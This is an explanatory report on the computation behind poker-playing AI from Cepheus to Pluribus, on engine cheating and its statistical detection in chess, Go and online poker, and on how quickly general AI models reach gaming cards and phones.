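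Cepheus used a faster variant called CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero. In ordinary CFR, an action that did badly early on may need many good rounds before its total regret turns positive. With CFR+, the program tries it again as soon as it proves useful. The team also used compression to cut the storage needed from 262 terabytes to less than 11.

The finished strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb. Bowling and colleagues chose 1 mbb as the limit for calling the game "essentially" solved, based on someone who plays perfectly against the program for 70 years, 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour. That is about 61 million hands. Luck varies by about 5,000 mbb per hand, so the smallest loss rate that this person could reliably detect is

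1.64 × 5,000 / √61,000,000 ≈ 1.05 mbb

Once the strategy exists, a program only has to look up the right entry to play. The same approach can't work directly for no-limit poker. Two-player limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, but the no-limit version has about 10¹⁶¹, because players can choose from thousands of bet sizes.

### Libratus and the supercomputer

Programmers make no-limit poker small enough for CFR by using abstraction, which treats similar situations as identical. Action abstraction keeps only a few bet sizes, since betting $101 is hardly different from betting $100. Card abstraction groups similar hands. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that their program sorted the 2.4 billion possible hands in the last betting round into 1.25 million groups. Altogether, abstraction cut the game from 10¹⁶¹ decision points to 10¹².

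CFR then produced a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game. On its own, a blueprint has serious weaknesses. If an opponent bets an amount that isn't in the abstraction, the program has to round it to one that is, and opponents can exploit the rounding error. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) tested leading programs of this kind and found that a simple attack could win more than 3,000 mbb from them, four times what they would have lost by folding every hand.

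Libratus therefore used the blueprint mainly for the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, it solved the rest of the hand again in much greater detail. It repeated this whenever the opponent bet, using the exact bet size instead of rounding it. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that this reduced exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mbb in a small test game.

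The remaining part of a hand is called a subgame, and a program can't safely solve it in isolation. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains that the best strategy in a subgame can depend on what the player would have done in other parts of the game. For example, if a new strategy rarely bluffed in one subgame, opponents could steer play towards it. During the calculation, Libratus therefore gave its imagined opponent a choice, for each hand it might hold, between playing the subgame and taking the amount that hand was worth under the blueprint. The solver looked for a strategy that made none of these hands more valuable to the opponent than they were under the blueprint.

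Re-solving made a large difference. The blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the best program of 2016, by 8 ± 15 mbb, while the full program won by 63 ± 28. In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four top specialists over 20 days. It won by 147 mbb per hand and beat each of them.

All this took a great deal of computation on Bridges, a supercomputer in Pittsburgh. The total was about 25 million core-hours:

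| Purpose | Core-hours |
|---|---|
| Experiments and evaluation | 13 million |
| Abstraction and blueprint | 6 million |
| Solving subgames | 3 million |
| Improving the blueprint in the background | 3 million |

Carnegie Mellon University, where the researchers worked, gives a figure of 15 million. Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon AI Ups the Ante in 20-Day Poker Fest* (2017) reported the same number at the start of the match, when the total was still rising, which explains at least part of the difference.

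Libratus played eight hands at once, using 50 nodes for each, according to New Equipment Digest's *AI Dominance No Bluff; Beats World's Best Poker Players*. It used another 196 nodes to improve its play in the background. The total of 596 is consistent with the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's figure of about 600.

### DeepStack on a gaming card

A few weeks earlier, DeepStack, a program from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, had already beaten professionals while running on one GeForce GTX 1080, a graphics card made for gaming PCs. It played 33 of them in November and December 2016, taking about three seconds per action.

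Before each action, DeepStack solved a small part of the game, usually up to the end of the current betting round, instead of storing a strategy for the whole game. A neural network estimated how the rest of the hand would turn out. Because a poker situation has no single value, the network's input included the probability of every hand each player might hold, and its output was a value for each of those hands.

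To produce training examples for the network, Moravčík and colleagues solved 10 million random situations from the third betting round, which took more than 175 core-years, or about 1.5 million core-hours. Solving another million from the second round took half a year of GPU time.

DeepStack won by 492 ± 220 mbb over 44,852 hands. A statistical method that corrects for much of the luck in the cards put the margin at 486 ± 40 mbb. Without that method, the same precision would have required about 30 times as many hands.

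DeepStack's larger margin doesn't mean it was stronger than Libratus, which won by 147 mbb. DeepStack's opponents weren't specialists in two-player poker, and only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands requested. The best of those 11 lost by an estimated 70 ± 119 mbb, which is too uncertain to be a clear defeat. Brown and colleagues also note that DeepStack was never shown to beat the leading earlier programs.

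### Looking ahead without reaching the end

Whenever Libratus searched, it solved the subgame to the end of the hand. Too much of the hand remained in the first two rounds to do this, so it needed a very detailed blueprint for those rounds. Stopping the search early would have removed this need, but the obvious way to do that fails.

The scissors game shows why. Suppose a program looks one move ahead and assumes that its opponent will play the equilibrium strategy. Rock is then worth

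0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = 0

Paper and Scissors are also worth 0, so the search rates playing Rock every time as highly as any other strategy. A real opponent would notice and switch to Paper.

Brown and colleagues solved this by letting the imagined opponent choose among several strategies at the point where the search stops. In the example, these could be Rock, Paper and Scissors. The opponent chooses without seeing the program's move, just as in the real game. Always playing Rock now loses to Paper, and the search finds the correct 40–40–20 mix.

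In poker, each of these choices is a complete plan for the rest of the hand, called a continuation. One is the blueprint, and the others are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. To make the version that folds more, the program multiplies each chance of folding by 10 and rescales the probabilities. If the blueprint folds 10% of the time, calls 60% and raises 30%, the new version folds 53% of the time.

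The search no longer has to reach the end of the hand because it needs only the average result of each continuation. The program can look up that average in a table or estimate it by quickly playing out some hands. In a test on a shorter form of poker, solving to the end would have required a subgame about 10,000 times larger.

A few continuations are enough because the opponent can choose a different one in each situation. With 10 continuations and 100 situations, the opponent has 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations.

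Brown and colleagues used this method in Modicum, a program for two-player no-limit poker. Its blueprint took 700 core-hours, about a week's work for a four-core laptop. It played on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and averaged 20 seconds per hand. They tested three versions against two earlier champion programs:

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb) | Against Slumbot (mbb) |
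|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one continuation | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several continuations | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Baby Tartanian8's strategy took about 2 million core-hours to compute, nearly 3,000 times as many as Modicum's. During play, Baby Tartanian8 only looked up its moves, while Modicum used up to 80 core-seconds per hand (four cores for 20 seconds). At that rate, Modicum would have to play about 90 million hands before its total computation matched Baby Tartanian8's.

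Modicum showed that a laptop could outplay Baby Tartanian8, the best program of 2016, but it didn't show that a laptop could beat the best humans. Modicum never played a match against professionals, and it was probably weaker than Libratus, which had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by a much larger margin.

### Pluribus and six-player poker

Pluribus extended the method to six players. It followed its blueprint in the first betting round and searched in later rounds, or sooner if an opponent made an unusual bet. Each search used four continuations for each player. Before acting, Pluribus calculated a strategy for every hand it could be holding, so that its bets wouldn't give away its actual hand.

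Brown and Sandholm computed Pluribus's blueprint in eight days on a 64-core server, using 12,400 core-hours. They put the cost at about $144 at cloud prices of the time. During play, Pluribus ran on two Intel server processors with less than 128 gigabytes of memory. *Let's Read*, a forum post about their paper, priced the processors at $500 each and the memory at $750. This hardware was affordable but still more powerful than an ordinary PC, as the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn't Chess—Times Six* notes.

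In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. It won 48 mbb per hand with a standard error of 25. The result is statistically significant under the one-sided test Brown and Sandholm used, but the true margin could be from about zero to nearly 100 mbb per hand. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won by 32 mbb per hand with a standard error of 15. Together, the two tests make it likely that Pluribus was stronger than its opponents, but they don't show by how much.

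The table separates the computation before play from the hardware used during it:

| Program | Game | Core-hours beforehand | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus (2015) | Two players, limit | 7.9 million | Looks up a stored strategy |
| DeepStack (2016) | Two players, no-limit | 1.5 million, plus half a GPU-year | One gaming graphics card |
| Libratus (2017) | Two players, no-limit | 6 million for the blueprint | 50 nodes (1,400 cores) per game |
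| Modicum (2018) | Two players, no-limit | 700 | Four cores |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six players, no-limit | 12,400 | 28 cores |

Faster chips explain almost none of the drop in hardware from Libratus to Pluribus. Each node of Bridges, the supercomputer that ran Libratus, had 28 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. Pluribus played with the same number of cores and about as much memory as one node, or about a fiftieth of the hardware Libratus used.

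Preparing Pluribus took 12,400 core-hours. The fairest comparison is with the 6 million core-hours used for Libratus's blueprint, about 480 times as many. Libratus's total of 25 million core-hours is about 2,000 times the Pluribus figure, but that total includes experiments, which the Pluribus figure leaves out.

Even the smaller factor comes from comparing programs built for different goals. A strategy close to equilibrium is safe against any opponent in two-player poker, but not with six players, because players who each choose an equilibrium strategy may end up with a combination that isn't an equilibrium. With Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm aimed only to beat strong humans in practice. Six-player poker is harder in theory, but Pluribus may have needed less precision to win, since its opponents had no near-perfect strategy either. The comparison between Modicum and Baby Tartanian8 is cleaner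 because they played the same game against each other.

### What players can use now

Brown and Sandholm didn't release the code of Libratus or Pluribus, because people play poker for money online. Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group published the code of *CFR+*, the program that solved limit poker. Other researchers have built on the published methods. *DecisionHoldem* (2022) describes a two-player program that combines a blueprint with depth-limited search and beat Slumbot.

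Poker players mostly use commercial programs called solvers, which calculate near-equilibrium strategies to study. Early solvers offered only situations that their makers had solved in advance. According to the poker magazine Card Player, GTO Wizard AI, released in mid-2023, lets users set details such as the players' possible hands and the number of chips, and gives them analysis that once took hours of computation. Some players have also used such tools against the rules during online games.

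The company's program, GTO Wizard AI, is now much stronger than the champions of the 2010s. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that it beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands, or 194 mbb per hand. Modicum had beaten Slumbot by 11 mbb per hand. The larger margin doesn't prove that GTO Wizard AI is less exploitable than Modicum by a similar amount, because a program can also win more by better punishing one opponent's mistakes. When Bowling and colleagues tested older limit programs against Cepheus, the one from 2009 lost less than its 2008 predecessor but was far more exploitable.

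Since 2026, developers have been able to test their programs against GTO Wizard AI through a public interface. Because they connect to it over the internet, they can't tell from the results how much hardware it needs. DeepStack, which ran on a graphics card, and Modicum, which ran on four cores, are still better evidence that a home computer can run a no-limit poker program.

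## What has cheating shown about superhuman chess in every pocket?

Chess engines far stronger than any human are free and run on phones, so organisers can't keep them away from players who want to cheat. They search players, ban phones from the playing hall, analyse suspicious games and suspend offenders. Few top players have been proven to have used engines at in-person tournaments. Cheating is much more common online, and harder to prove, because no one can search the player's room. Suspicion has also harmed players whom no investigation found guilty.

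### Cheating at the board

In 2015 FIDE banned the grandmaster Gaioz Nigalidze for three years because he had analysed a game in progress with an engine on an iPod. In 2019 it banned Igors Rausis for six years for using a phone, doubling the usual penalty because he had confessed to several violations. Both lost their grandmaster titles.

Kirill Shevchenko's case is better documented. During the Spanish Team Championship in October 2024, someone found a phone in a toilet with a handwritten note asking people not to touch it. The arbiters locked the toilet and watched for anyone trying to get back in. According to FIDE's *Decision Case no. 6/2024*, Shevchenko, one of the world's top 100 players, tried the locked door but didn't use another toilet that was open. His opponents in the first two rounds had both complained that he kept leaving the board. The organisers expelled him.

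Within days, Shevchenko admitted using the phone during a game. He said he had opened Lichess, a chess website that offers free engine analysis, but denied that he had effectively cheated. In March 2025 a FIDE panel found him guilty of attempted cheating rather than cheating, because there was no evidence in the file that he had used an engine. It banned him for three years, suspended the last year and let him keep his title.

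Both sides appealed. In August 2025, the appeal panel ruled that Shevchenko's confession was sufficient proof of cheating and that the rules treat an attempt as seriously as a completed act (FIDE, *Decision Case No. 06/2024*, 2025). It upheld the ban and revoked his grandmaster title. The active part of the ban ended on 18 October 2026, according to FIDE. Chess.com reported in *FIDE Strips Shevchenko Of GM Title, Upholds 3-Year Ban In Cheating Case* that he is one of four players to have lost the title.

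Players without the title have received shorter bans. FIDE banned one player for a year in 2014 for using chess software on a phone. It banned two others for two years each in cases from 2015 and 2016. The Belgian player Stefan Docx received a one-year ban for refusing a body scan, according to *Kirill Shevchenko Receives 3-Year Ban For Cheating Incident, Admits to Hiding Phone*.

### How statistics can reveal engine help

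Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, analyses suspicious games for FIDE. He rated Deep Blue and Kasparov by working out their strength from their moves. When he looks for cheating, he instead starts with the player's rating and predicts how often someone of that strength would choose the move a chess engine ranks first.

An engine scores the legal moves in each position. The analysis leaves out opening moves that players know by heart and positions where one side is winning easily. For each remaining position, a statistical model estimates the probability, p, that someone with the player's rating would play the engine's top move. If one move is much better than the rest, most strong players will find it, so matching the engine is weak evidence of cheating. When several moves are almost equally good, even a grandmaster will often choose a different one from the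 engine.

Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of matches. The z-score measures how far the actual number, m, is above it, in standard deviations:

z = (m − Σp) / √(Σp(1 − p))

Suppose a player has nine games with 25 usable positions each, and a 55% chance of matching the engine's move in every position. The player would be expected to match it about 124 times (0.55 × 225), with a standard deviation of 7.5. A player who matches it 146 times has a z-score of about 3. Regan also runs a similar test on the size of the player's mistakes, which can reveal someone who avoids the engine's first choice but always plays one of its other good moves.

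### Ten thousand honest players

A high z-score can also come from luck, and with enough players some honest ones will have high scores. If the model is accurate and its scores follow a bell curve, testing 10,000 honest players should give these results:

| Threshold | Chance that an honest player exceeds it | Expected number among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 228 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 161 | 62 |
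| 3 | 1 in 741 | 13 or 14 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.3 |
| 4.5 | 1 in 294,000 | 0.03 |

FIDE requires a z-score of 4.5 to establish cheating from statistics alone, but only 2.5 if there is other evidence, such as a hidden phone. Suppose 100 cheats play alongside 10,000 honest players, and half of the cheats score above 2.5. About 62 honest players would also score above 2.5 by chance, so a player flagged at that threshold is more likely to be innocent than guilty.

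Now suppose the arbiters have physical evidence against 20 players, of whom ten are innocent. The expected number of players scoring above 2.5 is about five among the ten cheats, but only 0.06 among the ten innocent players. The same score is now strong evidence of cheating, because the arbiters had already narrowed the field using evidence unrelated to the moves.

Regan's tests did not settle Shevchenko's case. According to FIDE's Fair Play Commission, which investigates cheating, he scored above 2.5 on three of eight tests on the game in which he admitted using the phone. The commission accepted that it couldn't pick out one game and ignore the other five tests. If eight tests were independent, an honest player would have a 5% chance of exceeding 2.5 on at least one, compared with 0.6% on a single test. The first panel concluded that the scores neither proved cheating nor cleared him.

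### Why a few moves of help are hard to detect

A player who copies the engine on every move is easy to catch. One who consults it only occasionally is much harder to detect, because a strong player would have found many of the same moves anyway. In the example above, each move taken from the engine adds only 0.45 matches on average, since the player already had a 55% chance of choosing it. The table shows how many games it would take for the average cheat to reach each threshold:

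| Moves taken from the engine per game | Extra matches per game | Games to reach 2.5 | Games to reach 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 11.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 22 | 69 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 191 | 619 |

The numbers would be lower for a cheat who asks for help only in difficult positions, where the player is less likely to find the engine's move alone. But help also makes more difference there, so the cheat can ask less often. A grandmaster might find a winning opportunity even if an accomplice signals only that one exists.

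Statistics are therefore better at catching crude cheating than careful cheating. A low z-score doesn't prove that a player is honest, and the few proven cases among grandmasters don't show how many others used an engine sparingly.

### The Niemann affair

In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen lost to the 19-year-old American grandmaster Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis and withdrew from the tournament the next day. Niemann then admitted he had cheated in online games when he was 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating at the board. Carlsen said he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

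In October 2022 Chess.com alleged that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some of them as late as 2020. It reported no direct evidence that he had cheated in person. Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2023, and the parties settled that August. Chess.com stood by its findings about online play but let Niemann return to the site. Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence of cheating in their game.

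No one has shown that Niemann cheated in that game or any other played in person. In December 2023 FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless accusation.

### FIDE suspends an accuser

In July 2026 FIDE suspended Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion whom Deep Fritz beat in 2006, for how he had accused others of cheating online. In FIDE's *Decision Case no. 12/2025* (2026), a three-member panel found unanimously that his repeated posts about named players amounted to bullying. It also found, by two votes to one, that he had made reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations.

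Kramnik relied mainly on winning streaks, accuracy scores and performance ratings. The experts the Fair Play Commission consulted, including Regan and Sonas, objected to using accuracy scores and performance ratings as proof and warned that streaks need careful interpretation. Another of the experts, grandmaster David Smerdon, applied Kramnik's settings to Chess.com's top 50 blitz players and found that their streaks were consistent with normal variation. Kramnik had singled out Hikaru Nakamura and Daniel Naroditsky, among others, but Regan found no evidence that either had cheated in Titled Tuesday, a weekly Chess.com tournament.

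Long streaks look more suspicious than they are because top players play so many games online. A player who wins 90% of games against weaker opponents has only a 1.5% chance of winning the next 40 in a row. Over 10,000 games, though, the same player should have about 15 streaks of at least that length:

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 15

The factor of 0.1 is the chance that the game before a streak was not a win, so the formula counts each streak only once. An accuser who searches thousands of games for the longest streak will nearly always find one that looks impossible.

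The Czech grandmaster David Navara told FIDE that the accusations had caused him panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Naroditsky denied cheating and said that, since the accusations, people assumed the worst whenever he played well. He died in October 2025, aged 29. A toxicology report attributed his death to an abnormal heartbeat caused by an accidental overdose, according to Brown (2026), in *Chess federation suspends former world champion*. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death without implying that the accusations had caused it.

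The panel's chairman, Khaled Arfa, disagreed with the finding that Kramnik had made reckless accusations. He argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation, and that complaints by other top players had given him acceptable grounds for suspicion. The majority answered that even a suspicion worth investigating privately doesn't justify a public accusation, and that Kramnik should have used FIDE's confidential reporting system.

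FIDE banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid service to chess. The Court of Arbitration for Sport scheduled a hearing on his appeal for 4 December 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026).

### How common is cheating online?

In 2020 Chess.com reported that it was closing more than 500 accounts a day for cheating, or over 180,000 a year at that rate. The first Shevchenko ruling cites only five earlier fair-play cases. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because FIDE normally leaves domestic cases to national federations, and an online account can belong to a player of any age or strength.

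The number of closed accounts measures how often the site takes action, not how many people cheat. One person can open several accounts, some cheaters escape detection, and the site may close some accounts by mistake. The number can also rise because more people are playing or because detection has improved. Still, the closures show that engine use online is a routine problem rather than a few scandals.

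Cheating is easier online because the engine can run on a second device next to the player or on the same computer. The site records the moves and the time spent on each, but not what happens in the room. It can compare many games by the same player and look for signs such as spending as long on easy moves as on difficult ones. A cheat who knows about these checks can vary the timing and use the engine sparingly.

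### Controls on players instead of engines

Chess organisers rely on several measures, each of which blocks a different way of getting help:

| Measure | What it makes harder | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Phone bans and scanners | Bringing a device to the board | A device hidden elsewhere in the building |
| Rules about leaving the playing area | Using a hidden device | A signal from an accomplice in the hall |
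| Delayed broadcasts | Help from someone following the game online | A phone in the toilet |
| Cameras and screen sharing online | Running an engine within view | A device or person out of view |
| Statistical tests | Frequent engine use | Help on a few moves |

The Sinquefield Cup's organisers added a 15-minute broadcast delay after Carlsen withdrew. With the delay, an accomplice watching from outside usually sees a position several moves old, so the engine's advice comes too late. *Shevchenko Given 75-Day Ban Amid Cheating Investigation, Misses European Club Cup* reports that an arbiter in Melilla had warned Shevchenko that he needed permission to leave the playing area. He still used the phone.

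FIDE's rules also reduce what investigators have to prove. Players caught with a device often claim they didn't use it, which is hard to disprove. Because the rules treat an attempt as cheating, investigators don't have to prove which moves came from an engine. FIDE also punishes players who refuse a scan, so they can't escape a penalty simply by preventing the search.

These controls govern the conditions of play, not who can download Stockfish or how fast a phone may be. Restrictions on the software or the phones would be hard to enforce, because people already have the program and use the same phones for everything else. A tournament has known players, a fixed place and a limited duration, and an arbiter can stop a game or change its result. Opponents can lose prize money, rating points and titles to a cheat, but one cheat can affect only a limited number of games. The damage from false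 suspicion is harder to contain, because an arbiter can't undo an accusation that has spread online.

### Online Go and poker

Go has had similar cases. In 2020 the Korea Baduk Association, which governs professional Go in South Korea, suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year for using AI in an online game. In 2018 officials of a European online league found an Italian player guilty of cheating, largely because his moves closely matched those of the program Leela. An appeals panel later cleared him for lack of proof. Professionals now study with Go programs and copy many of the programs' opening moves, so honest players also match the programs more often than they used to.

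In online poker, the main concern is real-time assistance, which means using a solver or its stored strategies during a hand. In 2020 the poker site GGPoker banned 13 accounts for this and confiscated about $1.2 million. Detection is harder than in chess because good strategies mix several actions, so there is often no single best move to match. If a solver bets 60% of the time in one type of situation and a strong human bets 55%, it would take about 600 such situations, even with perfect records, for the difference to reach 2.5 standard deviations. Combining many types of situation makes the test stronger, but players who study with solvers between games also learn to imitate them. Cheating in poker also takes money from the other players, who may not get it back even if the site catches the cheat.

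## How fast are general AI models reaching consumer hardware?

In August 2025, a gaming graphics card could run AI models that did about as well on standard tests as the best models had done 6 to 12 months earlier. By August 2026, models small enough for a phone had matched science test scores that the best systems had reached about a year and a half earlier. By comparison, Deep Blue's playing strength took roughly 12 years to reach a phone. But test scores cover only part of what a general AI model does, and small models tend to do better on well-known tests than on other tasks.

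### What one gaming card can run

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how far AI models that run on consumer GPUs, the graphics cards sold for home computers, lag behind frontier models, the most capable of their day. Its 2025 study compared frontier models with the best open-weight models that fit on one card. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but most frontier models are closed, so people can use them only through the developer's service.

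| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions, multiple choice | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score on several tests | 6.3 months |
| LMArena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The first three lags overlap, because the index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

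Whether a model fits on a card depends mainly on its number of parameters. Epoch assumed quantization, which stores the parameters at lower precision, to about 4 bits each instead of the usual 16. With overheads, that comes to 0.54 bytes per parameter. The card also has to hold a working record of the text so far, which grows with every token (a word or part of a word). For an RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500, the calculation is

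```
  32.0 GB   memory on the card
−  7.1 GB   working record for 8,000 tokens
−  2.1 GB   other software
= 22.8 GB   left for the model
```

Memory of 22.8 GB can hold about 42 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each, and Epoch set the limit at 40 billion. The limit for the previous card, the RTX 4090, was 28 billion.

Epoch then drew one trend line through the best scores of small open models and another through those of frontier models. The lag is the average time between the two lines. It also appears between individual models. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

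The 8,000-token allowance is tight for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Some average 20,000 tokens, and Epoch estimates that the working record would then take up about 16 GB. That would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters, fewer than EXAONE 4.0 and several other leading models in the study have. Owners can shrink the record with other techniques, or move part of the model to the computer's main memory and accept slower answers.

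### Has the lag changed since 2025?

Results from 2026 suggest that models that run on consumer hardware lag the frontier by most of a year. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 at its low and medium reasoning settings on the company's index. Gemma 4 31B came out just under eight months after GPT-5. The lag behind the frontier was probably longer, because GPT-5 is stronger at its high setting.

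A second estimate comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests on one scale. Epoch AI gives 144.9 points to a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, released in February 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the index in March 2025 with 144.6 points. This implies a lag of nearly 11 months, but the estimate is rough because the Qwen model's uncertainty range runs from 141 to 151. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the range spans about nine months of progress.

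Small models have kept improving since then. In August 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point behind two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. The scores show how capable a 27-billion-parameter model can now be. They don't show how far it lags behind the frontier, because the larger open models were themselves behind the best closed ones.

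Models with equal overall scores can also differ greatly on individual tests. On a test that rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones, the two small models that matched GPT-5 in April scored −42 and −45, against −10 for GPT-5. Qwen3.5 27B made up for this by scoring higher on tasks that require using tools and working through several steps, 55 against 46. Users may find it as good as GPT-5 for such tasks, but they will find it worse for factual questions.

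### What a phone can run

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) reports tests of 41 quantized model versions that each need no more than 8 GB of memory, including the memory used to hold 8,000 tokens of context. Of these, 33 ran on an iPhone 17 Pro.

Nanbeige4.2-3B, with about 3 billion parameters, scored 67% on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3.5 9B scored 79% without its reasoning mode, but it used 6.9 GB of memory, which leaves little room for other apps on a phone with 12 GB. In Epoch's 2025 data, the first frontier model above 67% was o1 in December 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 79% in February 2025. Phone-sized models were therefore at most 18 to 20 months behind on this test. The lag could be shorter, because both small models may have come out well before they were tested.

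Artificial Analysis measured the models' quality by running the same builds on other hardware. Liquid AI, which makes some of the models tested, measured the builds' speed and memory use on the phone. In the quality tests, a model could write up to 16,000 tokens per answer, regardless of how long that would have taken on a phone.

Nanbeige4.2-3B produces about 14 tokens per second on the iPhone. An answer of 16,000 tokens would take 19 minutes. In one minute it can write about 850 tokens, so it has to stop before finishing most of its reasoning. Artificial Analysis also calculated scores with each answer cut off at the number of tokens the phone could produce in a minute:

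| Model | Average score, 16,000 tokens | Average score, one minute |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 38 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning) | 61 | 14 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | 47 |

Each score is the average of five tests, which cover tool use, instruction following, factual knowledge, science and mathematics. LFM2.5-8B-A1B does best under the time limit because it uses only about 1 billion of its 8 billion parameters for each token. Such a model, called a mixture of experts, needs as much memory as a large model but runs almost as fast as a small one.

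A chess engine on a phone plays at superhuman strength within seconds. The phone models in these tests reach their best scores only if the user waits several minutes for some answers. If waiting times were equal, phone models would lag behind models in data centres by much more than 20 months.

The tests also leave out the hardest work that frontier models do. Artificial Analysis chose easier tests for phones because small models score near zero on long, multi-step tasks. No one can usefully measure the lag on such tasks until small models start to complete some of them.

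### Open models that need a server

The strongest open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, the parameters would take up about 407 GB, roughly the combined memory of 13 RTX 5090s. Organisations with their own servers can run models this large, so the time it takes open-weight models to reach frontier capabilities is a rough lower limit on the wait for home users.

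From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, on Epoch AI's index. An earlier Epoch AI study found a gap of three months, or about 7 points.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch repeatedly recalculated the index from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an older frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's main score has to be higher, the lag rises to six months. Dividing the 8-point gap by the frontier's gain of 14 points a year gives about seven months, so the stricter definition seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "months behind".

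*How far behind are open models?*, by the makers of the WeirdML benchmark, uses a simpler method. It sets score thresholds on 17 tests, usually every five percentage points, and records when the first closed model and the first open model crossed each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, an open model, crossed them 4.3 months later. In 2026 the gap was 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions.

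Some of this difference may have other causes. To keep private questions secret, testers often run open models through outside companies that promise not to store data, and those companies sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and this could have inflated its models' scores. Both effects would make the private gap look too large.

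The gap in cybersecurity is similar. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

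The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber tasks at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on a separate cyber index in October.

### Why small models may be tuned to tests

Developers can raise a model's test score without improving it as much at other things. They may fail to remove test questions from the training data, keep adjusting the model until its score on a popular test goes up, or train it mainly on the kinds of problem that tests contain. That last practice can happen without any intention to cheat, because problems with answers a computer can check are convenient for both training and testing.

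Epoch thinks small open models are especially likely to be tuned in this way, and that their lag in practical use may be somewhat longer than its study found. One plausible reason is that a model with 4 billion parameters can't hold all the knowledge of a frontier model, so its developer may concentrate on skills that buyers will see in published test results. Large developers of closed models also have more business customers, whose complaints reveal weaknesses that tests miss.

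Some models in Epoch's data compare well with a rival on one benchmark but poorly on another. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini at 60%, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, where o1-mini scored 74%. Tencent may have tuned the model to GPQA Diamond, or training in step-by-step reasoning could have helped it more with science problems than with general knowledge. Either way, the GPQA Diamond scores alone make the small model look closer to o1-mini than it was.

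LMArena is harder to prepare for because users ask their own questions, and it showed the longest lag in the 2025 study. But users may vote for a pleasant style over a correct answer. If small models gain as much from familiar questions as large open models seem to, a seven-month lag on public tests could be a year or more on private ones.

### How fast are prices falling?

Falling prices are a rough indication of how much less computation a model of a given quality needs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But newer models often use more tokens per answer, so a lower price per token doesn't always make an answer cheaper.

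Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by calculating what each model cost to complete a whole test. They used prices from April 2024 to late 2025 and fitted the equation

log(price) = a + b × log(s / (1 − s)) + c × t

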